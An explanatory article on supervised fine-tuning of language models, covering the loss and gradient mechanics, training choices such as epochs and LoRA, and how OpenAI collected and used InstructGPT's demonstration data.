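# Supervised fine-tuning for question answering: the InstructGPT method and its tests on narrow synthetic data

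## Why does a pretrained language model often fail to answer a question?

Supervised fine-tuning adapts a language model, a program that produces text, by training it further on prompts paired with good responses. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and carries out requests. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI, the developer of both models, presented in January 2022. InstructGPT followed instructions far better than the original GPT-3, and supervised fine-tuning was the first of its three training steps. Researchers have since repeated that step with much narrower examples, often machine-written and all from one source, to find out how much of the ability to answer comes from the examples and how much the model already had.

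A pretrained model can hold the answer to a question in its parameters and still respond with something else because of what pretraining rewards.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. For any stretch of tokens, it computes how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

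P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. Nobody labels the text or marks which parts of it are answers.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of the training mix. Another 22% came from a smaller web collection, 16% from two sets of books and 3% from English Wikipedia.

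To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The prompt is in effect the opening of a document, and the output is a guess at how that document continues, whether or not the prompt is a question.

A pretrained language model predicts what would follow a question in real documents, which is only sometimes an answer. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) notes that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, so pretraining includes some direct practice at the task. But a question in an exam paper may be followed by answer options, one in a list of essay topics by another topic, and one at the end of a web page by the footer. A good predictor has to spread its probability over all of these continuations. Jan Leike,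 then a researcher at OpenAI, told Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then one about the big bang.

Making a pretrained model larger does not fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model more than twice the size of GPT-3, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly gave George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a stray "search:" label, a treaty on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind used for InstructGPT, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The base model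 could produce the right answer but had not learned to stop after giving it.

### What GPT-3 wrote

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), shows outputs from the largest GPT-3 beside outputs from InstructGPT. One prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, but GPT-3 continued with three more writing assignments: a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man with an adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. GPT-3's French is fluent and its assignments stay close to the theme, so trouble with the language doesn't explain the failure well. The request reads like the first line of a list of story ideas, which is an ordinary kind of document.

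Another prompt contains a short function that computes binomial coefficients, followed by a question about the purpose of the list C. GPT-3 produced four options, lettered A to D, and stopped without choosing one. InstructGPT answered that the list stores values of the coefficient as the function runs, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as not quite correct.

According to the caption, GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time, so it can answer, but unreliably. The first token or two plausibly determine whether it does. If the model samples "A.", the text looks like an exam and the most likely continuation is more options, whereas after "The" the most likely continuation is an explanation.

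These examples are illustrations and don't show how often GPT-3 fails in this way. The researchers chose the prompts to show particular behaviours, though they did not select among the outputs, and they acknowledge that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. The same pattern appears in the paper's appendix with quite different requests. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 responded with a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. Given a definition of "serendipity" and told to use the word in a sentence, it wrote three new definitions, each followed by the same instruction. Asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini, it supplied the recipe's missing last step, the baking time. InstructGPT also wrote the baking step before making the list, and most of the quantities it listed appear nowhere in the recipe.

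GPT-3 kept to the task on at least one of the appendix prompts, a news report on the death of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg followed by three numbered questions. It wrote three numbered answers. One was an exact and correct quotation. Another named Chief Justice John Roberts as the person who announced the death, although the report attributes the announcement to the court. A passage followed by a numbered list of questions has few likely continuations other than answers, which may be why GPT-3 wrote answers even when it got the content wrong.

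### Knowing a fact and stating it

The Ginsburg prompt is an example of open-book question answering, in which the model can draw on a text that contains the answer. In closed-book question answering, the prompt contains only the question, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) introduced the term "closed-book" in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, where they compare the task to an exam for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand.

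A closed-book question comes with no text to consult. To answer it, a model must have stored the fact and must produce it in reply to a question, although pretraining may have presented it only as a statement. Roberts and colleagues illustrate this with Franklin D. Roosevelt's date of birth. In pretraining, their model, Google's T5, fills gaps in a sentence that states the date. In fine-tuning, it receives only a question about the date and learns to output the answer.

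A fact can appear in a model's training text, and the model may still fail to recall it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested this in *NanoKnow* with nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text anyone can search. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and found a document in the pretraining text that answered the question for 66.2% of them. On those questions, the largest models, with 2.2 billion parameters, were right about 28% of the time without any source text in the prompt and about 53% of the time with an extract from the answering document. Except in the smallest models, accuracy without source text was more than twice as high for answers that occurred in more than fifty documents as for answers that occurred in one to five.

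A pretrained model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact, because the question fails to elicit the fact, or because the model continued the text with something other than an answer. One way to separate missing facts from the other two causes is to change the prompt without changing the model.

### The remedies available by early 2022

In few-shot prompting, the user puts worked examples of the task before the real question, all in the same layout, and the model continues the pattern. Its parameters do not change. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. A "zero-shot" prompt has no examples, and a "one-shot" prompt has one.

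Brown and colleagues tried all three on closed-book questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a T5 model fine-tuned on each set of questions for comparison.

| Set of questions | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, many examples | Fine-tuned T5 (11 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
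| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 50.1 |

On WebQuestions, another set of questions from web searches, GPT-3's score nearly tripled with examples and passed that of the fine-tuned T5. The examples answered other questions, so they can hardly have supplied the facts, and GPT-3 must already have contained many of the answers.

Some of GPT-3's zero-shot errors may have been right answers in the wrong form, which makes it hard to count the real failures. Automatic scoring compares the output with a list of accepted answers, and examples in the prompt also show the model how terse an answer should be. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 T5 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong, they judged only 62% of them to be truly wrong. Brown and colleagues suspect that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text. Examples helped much less on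 TriviaQA, which draws on quiz questions. This may be because trivia lists are common on the web, but *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) raises the possibility that most of the test questions and their answers were in GPT-3's pretraining data.

LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows the effect of examples more clearly. An ordinary language model cannot tell that the passage ends after one word, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Few-shot examples in a fill-in-the-blank layout raised GPT-3's accuracy to 86.4%, from 76.2% with no examples. A single example lowered accuracy to 72.5%, perhaps because the model needs several to recognize the pattern.

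Users of GPT-3 had simpler versions of the trick. Ouyang and colleagues give sample prompts, invented but modelled on real ones, that consist of a few lines marked Q and A and end at an empty A. Another sample, meant to get a passage simplified, says that the user's second grader asked what the passage means, quotes it, and ends where the user's plain-language version would begin. In each case the answer is the natural next line of the document. The method works, but the user has to write a new document of this sort for each new kind of task.

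The alternative was to change the model, and in 2021 two groups did so using collections of academic language tasks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested that GPT-3 did badly without examples because such prompts look unlike its pretraining text. They took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, summarization and sentiment analysis, wrote ten instruction templates for each, and fine-tuned a Google model of 137 billion parameters on the mixture. The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although each test excluded all datasets of that task type from training. On seven tasks that mostly involved finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its untuned base model on only three, as one would expect if tuning mainly helps when a request does not look like ordinary text. Sanh and colleagues applied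 the same idea to an 11-billion-parameter T5. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the FLAN and T0 data, but on requests from OpenAI's customers these did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the team's own demonstrations.

InstructGPT's training began with a supervised step, in which OpenAI hired people, whom it calls labelers, to write those demonstrations of good responses to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict them. Next, labelers ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how much a labeler would like a response and expresses this as a single score. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the fine-tuned model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm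 adjusts the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the supervised step. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, but many writers use the term only for the ranking and reinforcement learning steps. The InstructGPT outputs for the frog, the code and the zucchini all come from the model after the last step, so they are not enough to determine how much of the change the demonstrations had already produced.

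## What does supervised fine-tuning do, step by step?

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on demonstrations. Suppose one demonstration has the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?" and the response "Lima". The training software turns this pair into tokens, measures the probability the model gives the response, and adjusts the parameters to raise it.

### From a question to a sequence of tokens

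The software first puts the pair into a chat format, a fixed layout in which special tokens separate the user's text from the model's. The layout starts with a marker for the user's turn, followed by the question, a marker for the assistant's turn, the response and an end token. Lambert gives several such layouts, one derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language (ChatML). Some also allow a system message, which contains developer instructions that the user normally doesn't see.

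When someone uses the finished model, the software supplies everything up to and including the assistant marker, and the model generates text from there until it produces the end token. A response always follows the assistant marker in the fine-tuning data, whereas many things can follow a question in ordinary text. The wording of the markers seems to matter little. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced "user" and "assistant" in the markers with the letters A and B, and their conclusions about instruction following stayed the same.

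The model then processes the whole sequence in one forward pass and produces a probability distribution over the next token at each position. A causal mask prevents each position from using later tokens, so the model can't use "Lima" when it predicts the first word of the response. As *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains, most implementations also use teacher forcing, in which each prediction is based on the true earlier tokens. The model generates no text at this stage, so it predicts the end token after "Lima" even if it would have written something else there.

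### The loss on the response

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicted the response. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the response, with the end token last, then

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the response tokens, so the model uses the prompt to make its predictions but is not scored on predicting the prompt itself. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole response given the prompt. With natural logarithms, L is measured in nats.

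Here are some invented figures for the Peru example, assuming that "Lima" is a single token.

| Response token | Probability before training | Loss before | Probability after training | Loss after | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lima" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| End token | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.89 |
| Whole response | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 4.28 |

About two thirds of the reduction in loss comes from the end token. Learning only to name the city would have raised the probability of the whole response from 0.01 to 0.04, while learning only to stop would have raised it to 0.18. Before training, the model might well have correctly written "Lima" but then gone on to the capital of Chile instead of stopping.

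The two-thirds share depends on the invented figures and would be much smaller for a response of 200 tokens, only one of which is the end token. But real models show the same change. In a small training exercise that Lambert provides, a 1-billion-parameter base model, OLMo 2, initially rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends with the end token.

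Hewitt and colleagues reproduced part of the effect of fine-tuning without any demonstrations. They combined an untuned model, Llama-2-7B, with three hand-written rules that contained no facts. The rules slowly raised the probability of ending the response, penalized repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. An automatic judge preferred the result to the output of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B in 24.4% of comparisons, against 2.4% for the untuned model alone.

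A small set-up error can prevent a model from learning to stop. Software fills out the shorter examples in a batch with padding tokens, which do not count towards the loss, according to *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's guide to a widely used training tool. If the padding token and the end token are the same, the software may exclude both from the loss. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that the model may then fail to predict the end token properly.

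### The gradient and the weight update

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each number in the model changed slightly. It is simplest at the model's last step. There the model has a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

For a correct token y, the loss at one position is therefore −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ). *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (2025) works out the derivative, which is very short:

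∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

The target tᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. For "Lima" before training, the gradient is 0.20 − 1 = −0.80. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "Lima" goes up. If the model also gave "What" a probability of 0.10, as the start of another question, the gradient for that token is +0.10 and its logit goes down.

The gradients at one position add up to zero, so the upward push on "Lima" equals the sum of the downward pushes on all other tokens. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that this loss does not explicitly penalize wrong tokens. Their probabilities fall because all probabilities must add up to one.

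The gradient shrinks as the model improves. Once "Lima" has a probability of 0.80, its gradient is only −0.20, while the gradient for the end token goes from −0.95 to −0.10. The gradient is therefore largest in magnitude for the target tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, regardless of why that probability is low.

Logits are not parameters and training cannot set them directly. An algorithm called backpropagation carries the gradient back through the network to find out how much each weight contributed to the loss. The basic update to the weights θ is

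θ ← θ − η ∇L

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most developers use an optimizer called AdamW, which also rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. The same weights produce the responses to all other prompts, so an update on the Peru example can also change how the model answers a question about Chile or a request for a poem. Even so, the network's internal activations can stay nearly the same in direction, as Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found in a small model.

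### Long and short answers in the same batch

Each update usually uses a batch of many demonstrations, and the developer has to choose how to average their losses. Suppose a batch consists of the two-token Peru response and a 198-token essay. Averaging over all 200 tokens gives the Peru response 1% of the weight. Averaging within each response first, and then across the two responses, gives it 50%.

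The choice of how to average the loss can matter. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, describes a first attempt at fine-tuning that averaged the loss over all tokens. The model became much worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers added a second stage that averaged within each conversation first, and performance on those tasks recovered while the model kept its reasoning ability. The second stage also used longer inputs and a smaller batch, so the recovery can't be attributed to the averaging alone.

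### Choices in practice

**Masking the prompt.** Developers usually mask the prompt, meaning they leave it out of the loss, because they want the model to answer questions rather than predict them. For conversations with several turns, they must also choose which assistant turns to train on. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two approaches. For a version of the model that responds directly, the developers trained on every assistant turn. For a version that first writes out its reasoning, they trained only on the final turn, and created up to five training examples from each conversation by treating successive turns as the final one.

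Masking may not be the best choice for every dataset. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that with short responses, a small weight on the prompt tokens improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, trained five models on three datasets with 35 combinations of prompt and response weights. The standard combination never had the best average score, and the best one beat it by 6.55% on average, with gains ranging from under 1% to about 20%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because they picked each best combination from 35 candidates using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain.

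**Number of epochs.** An epoch is one pass through the training data. Smaller datasets usually get more epochs. Chatterjee and colleagues used five for 1,000 examples, two for 52,000 and one for 150,000. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 epochs.

The best number of epochs, or passes through the training data, depends on what the developer measures. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. The loss on examples kept out of training was lowest at about two epochs and then rose, but task scores held steady or improved up to eight. With longer training on one task, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a general test of instruction following fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000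 new ones was a better use of computing time, lowering the held-out loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

Fine-tuning uses a lower learning rate than pretraining, partly to preserve what the model has already learned. Lambert's example is OLMo 2, which had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. Recent recipes that update all the weights use rates close to OLMo 2's fine-tuning rate. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ that falls to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ by the end of training. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) reports a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a smaller run, in which a 4-billion-parameter base model made one pass through about 61,000 conversations. With 128 conversations in each batch, the full run took 478 updates.

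**Full fine-tuning or LoRA.** Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the dimension B and A share, called the rank, is a typical 64, then B and A together hold about 3% as many numbers as W.

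LoRA needs far less memory than full fine-tuning because training stores gradients and optimizer values only for the small matrices it adds. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learns less efficiently once the data exceed the capacity of the added matrices. O'Neill and colleagues found LoRA slightly worse even with 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

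LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, about 10 times higher according to Thinking Machines and about 33 times higher according to O'Neill and colleagues. O'Neill and colleagues tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, which may explain part of the difference. Both groups agree that switching methods without changing the rate gives a poor result.

### The limits of imitation

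The loss measures how much probability the model gives to one written response, not how good the model's own responses are. "The capital of Peru is Lima" is also a good answer to the example question, but training on "Lima" alone makes the full sentence less likely.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. Suppose two models give "Lima" a probability of 0.80. One gives the remaining 0.20 to "The", the start of a correct sentence, and the other gives it to "Cusco", another Peruvian city. Both have a loss of 0.22 on that token, and the gradient pushes down "The" in one model as hard as "Cusco" in the other. If the demonstration's writer had mistakenly put "Cusco", training would have raised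 its probability the same way.

Some researchers have tried giving tokens different weights in the loss. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) proposes sorting tokens into groups, such as answers, citations and ordinary prose, and balancing the loss between the groups. *PriFT* (2026) compares standard fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with six reweighted versions. Standard fine-tuning averaged 23.3 over 16 attempts per problem, while five of the six alternatives scored between 35.8 and 39.2. The standard loss can therefore make poor use of good demonstrations, at least for this model, but reweighting does not check whether a demonstration is true.

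Teacher forcing causes a different problem. During training, the model always predicts the next token of a correct response written by someone else. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, and if it has just written "Cusco", the demonstrations include no examples of how to recover. Longer responses give it more chances to depart from the kind of text it was trained on. If it had a 1% chance of doing so at each token, it would depart at some point in 87% of 200-token responses, though many of these departures would be harmless changes of wording.

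Stiennon and colleagues compared imitation with training on human preferences, using summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters gave a perfect overall score to 20% of the summaries from a supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters and to 23% of the human-written summaries it was trained to imitate. A model of the same size, further trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences, got a perfect score 45% of the time. Imitation brought the supervised model close to the quality of its examples, but not past it. Reddit users had written those examples themselves, so better demonstrations might have improved the supervised model. Differences in length also explain about a third of the gap between the two models in a separate comparison with the human-written summaries.

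Reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the model's own responses, so it can also make bad ones less likely. Developers now also use a model's mistakes when preparing data for supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft each training response, and an evaluator explained what was wrong with the draft until a revised version passed. For tasks that take many steps, *Motif 3* used a preliminary model to find the decisions that tended to go wrong in failed attempts, and drew on these to build the training data. The loss itself still only raises the probability of the responses in the data.

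## How were InstructGPT's demonstrations collected and used?

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the responses in its training data, so the result depends heavily on who wrote those responses and for which prompts. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models on 12,725 demonstrations. Nearly 90% of the prompts came from its contractors rather than its customers, and OpenAI generated many of these automatically by rearranging the same hand-written examples.

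### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI wanted the kind of prompts that people would send to a model that follows instructions, but it did not yet have such a model. Users of the original GPT-3 seldom sent instructions, according to Ouyang and colleagues, presumably because GPT-3 handled them so unreliably. The labelers therefore had to write the first prompts themselves, in three forms:

- **Plain prompts** could set any task at all, provided the tasks as a whole were varied.
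- **Few-shot prompts** combined an instruction, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet", with several queries and their responses.
- **User-based prompts** followed the uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which developers use its models. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague descriptions of tasks.

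OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labelers' responses to these prompts and released the first InstructGPT model, which had only supervised training, as a beta in January 2021. People tried it in the Playground, a web interface to the API, and OpenAI collected their prompts for the next round of training after notifying them that it could do so. Ouyang and colleagues used no data from customers' finished products, because consent was easier to get in the Playground.

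OpenAI removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with a long shared opening, kept at most about 200 prompts from any one customer, and filtered personal information out of the training data. It also divided the data by customer, so no customer with prompts in the training set had prompts in the validation or test sets. But for most of the project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waiting list that started with its own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the group toward the company's networks.

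### Who wrote the demonstrations

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, violent or political passages, and ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI compared their answers with those of its own researchers. Candidates also wrote responses to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic group. It aimed for at least 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6 for the written responses, but these limits were flexible and the final choice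 was subjective.

The test thus favored people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The same researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the demonstrations reflect the researchers' idea of a good response as well as the labelers'. Even so, the labelers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons between outputs. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

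Labelers had to infer what the user wanted from each prompt, even if it contained only a few examples or the opening of a story. They skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. They also had to consider whether a response was true and harmless, but when these aims conflicted in the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first.

For the final evaluations, OpenAI reversed the order and told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the training labels and final ratings apply different standards. Ouyang and colleagues write that the models' greatest limitation is perhaps that they tend to follow even harmful instructions. OpenAI was considering training models to refuse some requests, but the right amount of caution varies between applications, and a model might also learn to refuse harmless requests.

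### What the demonstrations looked like

The lengths below cover the training and validation examples together.

| | Labelers' prompts | Customers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Validation examples | 1,550 | 103 |
| Median prompt length, in tokens | 324 | 67 |
| Median demonstration length, in tokens | 18 | 39 |
| Mean demonstration length, in tokens | 38 | 88 |

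Half of the demonstrations for labelers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, roughly one sentence, while the prompts were often hundreds of tokens long. Few-shot prompts would produce this combination, since a prompt with several labeled tweets may call for a one-word answer. Multiplying the number of examples by the mean lengths gives a total of about 620,000 tokens of demonstrations, compared with 300 billion in GPT-3's pretraining.

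Customers contributed only 1,430 training prompts to this step, from roughly 870 people or organizations. OpenAI used far more customer prompts later, with 26,584 in the reward model's training data and 31,144 in reinforcement learning.

One reason for the imbalance is that OpenAI turned each few-shot prompt into several training examples. Software made K examples from an instruction with K query-response pairs, each time using a different pair as the query and target response and putting the other K − 1 pairs in the prompt. For example, if a labeler wrote six tweets and labeled each as positive or negative, the first training example would show tweets two to six with their labels and tweet one without its label, which would be the target response. Repeating this for each tweet would produce six demonstrations from one instruction.

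Ouyang and colleagues call this construction synthetic, so the original InstructGPT data already included some synthetic examples. They were mildly synthetic, because people had written all the queries and responses and the software only recombined them. But the 11,295 examples must represent fewer separate tasks, possibly far fewer, and many share most of their text.

Labelers also annotated properties of the prompts, although the list changed during the project and they did not check every prompt for every property. They marked 27.4% of the supervised training prompts as closed-domain, meaning the response should use only information in the prompt, as in a summary of an article. This is nearly the opposite of closed-book question answering, despite the similar name. They also marked 17.9% as asking for a continuation of some text and 25.6% as setting an explicit constraint unrelated to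 safety, such as the length of the answer. A prompt could have more than one of these properties. Sensitive content appeared in 0.9% of the supervised training prompts, compared with 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts.

Over 96% of the data was in English, according to a classifier that OpenAI ran on about 110,000 prompts from all three training steps. Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or more, because the classifier made mistakes. At least 20 other languages appeared in small amounts.

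It is harder to tell how many of the demonstrations answered questions. The paper's breakdown of prompts by use describes the reward model's data, about 80% of which came from customers. In that data, 12.4% of prompts are "open QA", such as "Who built the statue of liberty?", and 2.6% are "closed QA", which supplies a source text, a list of facts or a set of possible answers. Another 45.6% ask for generated text, such as stories and advertisements. The 12.4% is a poor estimate of the share of closed-book questions among the demonstrations, because 89% of the supervised data came from labelers, and its long prompts and short responses suggest more classification and less free writing.

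When Ouyang and colleagues asked the final InstructGPT model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain out of its altered state. They suspect that the model accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one.

### The training settings

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes on the demonstrations. It used the Adam optimizer, which is similar to AdamW, with the following settings. The last column assumes that OpenAI used all 12,725 examples in each epoch.

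| Parameters | Initial learning rate | Examples per batch | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | about 400 |
| 6 billion | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | about 400 |
| 175 billion | 5.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | about 1,600 |

The researchers found these learning rates by trying seven values for each of the smaller models and five for the largest. Training started at the full rate, with no warm-up period, and the rate then fell along a cosine curve to 10% of its initial value. If η₀ is the initial rate, t the number of updates so far and T the total, a schedule of this kind is

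η(t) = η₀ · [0.1 + 0.45 · (1 + cos(πt/T))]

The rate falls slowly at first, reaches 55% of its initial value halfway through, and levels off near the end.

OpenAI trained all three models for 16 epochs, a number it also chose by experiment. Sixteen passes over such a small dataset give a model many chances to memorize it. OpenAI used residual dropout of 0.2, which zeroes a random fifth of the values that each layer adds to the network's running state during training. This usually reduces memorization because the model can't rely too heavily on any one value.

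### Why a worse validation loss came with better responses

The models overfit despite dropout, with validation loss starting to rise after the first of 16 epochs. Yet with more epochs, their responses got higher scores from the reward model and higher ratings from people. OpenAI had seen the same thing in an earlier project on summarizing books, and O'Neill and colleagues' later experiments on business tasks were consistent with this.

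Ouyang and colleagues report the effect without explaining it. The most likely reason is that the loss depends on the labeler's exact response, whereas a human rater sees only what the model writes.

Validation loss can rise while a model's answers improve, as an invented example shows. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, A and B, and half of the labelers would write A and half would write B. After one epoch, the model gives A and B a probability of 0.30 each and bad responses a total of 0.40. The validation loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20, whichever answer the labeler wrote. After 16 epochs, the model gives 0.90 to A, 0.05 to B and 0.05 to bad responses. The loss is now 0.11 if the labeler wrote A but 3.00 if the labeler wrote B, an average of 1.55. The validation loss has risen by almost a third, although the model now gives a good answer 95% of the time instead of 60%.

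In this example, the model has become too confident in one wording. That does little harm if people want only one good response, but it would matter to someone who wanted varied responses or used the model's probabilities to judge its certainty. More epochs could also make the model confident in a wrong answer, even if its average rating rises.

For each supervised model, OpenAI kept the version whose responses to the validation prompts scored highest on the reward model, because this score had predicted human preferences better than the validation loss had. The supervised models therefore depended partly on the labelers' rankings, which OpenAI had used to train the reward model, as well as on the demonstrations, although the rankings did not affect the loss or the gradients.

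Reinforcement learning started from separate models, not these 16-epoch ones. To make them, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 again on the same demonstrations, for only two epochs and with 10% pretraining data mixed in. It chose learning rates that gave a low validation loss on both the demonstrations and the pretraining text. The researchers had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, and only the 10% mixture stood out, though the choice seemed to matter little after reinforcement learning. Because the 16-epoch supervised model and the final InstructGPT model come from separate supervised runs, comparing them does not show one model before and after reinforcement learning.

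### The cost

Training the 175-billion-parameter supervised model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the supervised step needed about 0.13% as much computation. The final InstructGPT model of the same size took 60 petaflop/s-days. These figures exclude the computation used to search for good settings.

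Even 4.9 petaflop/s-days is more compute than the text alone seems to require. At GPT-3's compute per token, it would be enough to train on about 400 million tokens, but 16 passes over the training prompts and demonstrations total only about 90 million. Padding may account for the difference. If every example were padded to the model's full window of 2,048 tokens, 16 passes would total 417 million.

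OpenAI said in its January 2022 announcement that the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. Training the supervised model and the final model together took 1.8% of the pretraining computation, which is consistent with that claim.

### OpenAI's related models

OpenAI also tested fine-tuning on a far smaller set of demonstrations. *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset*, by Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, describes 80 question-and-answer texts of 40 to 340 words each. The texts modeled responses on sensitive subjects such as health, political opinion and violence. For example, one aim was to keep a model from diagnosing medical conditions. The set totaled about 120 kilobytes, less than one four-millionth of GPT-3's training text. Solaiman and Dennison published the paper in June 2021, five months after the first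 InstructGPT beta but before the InstructGPT paper.

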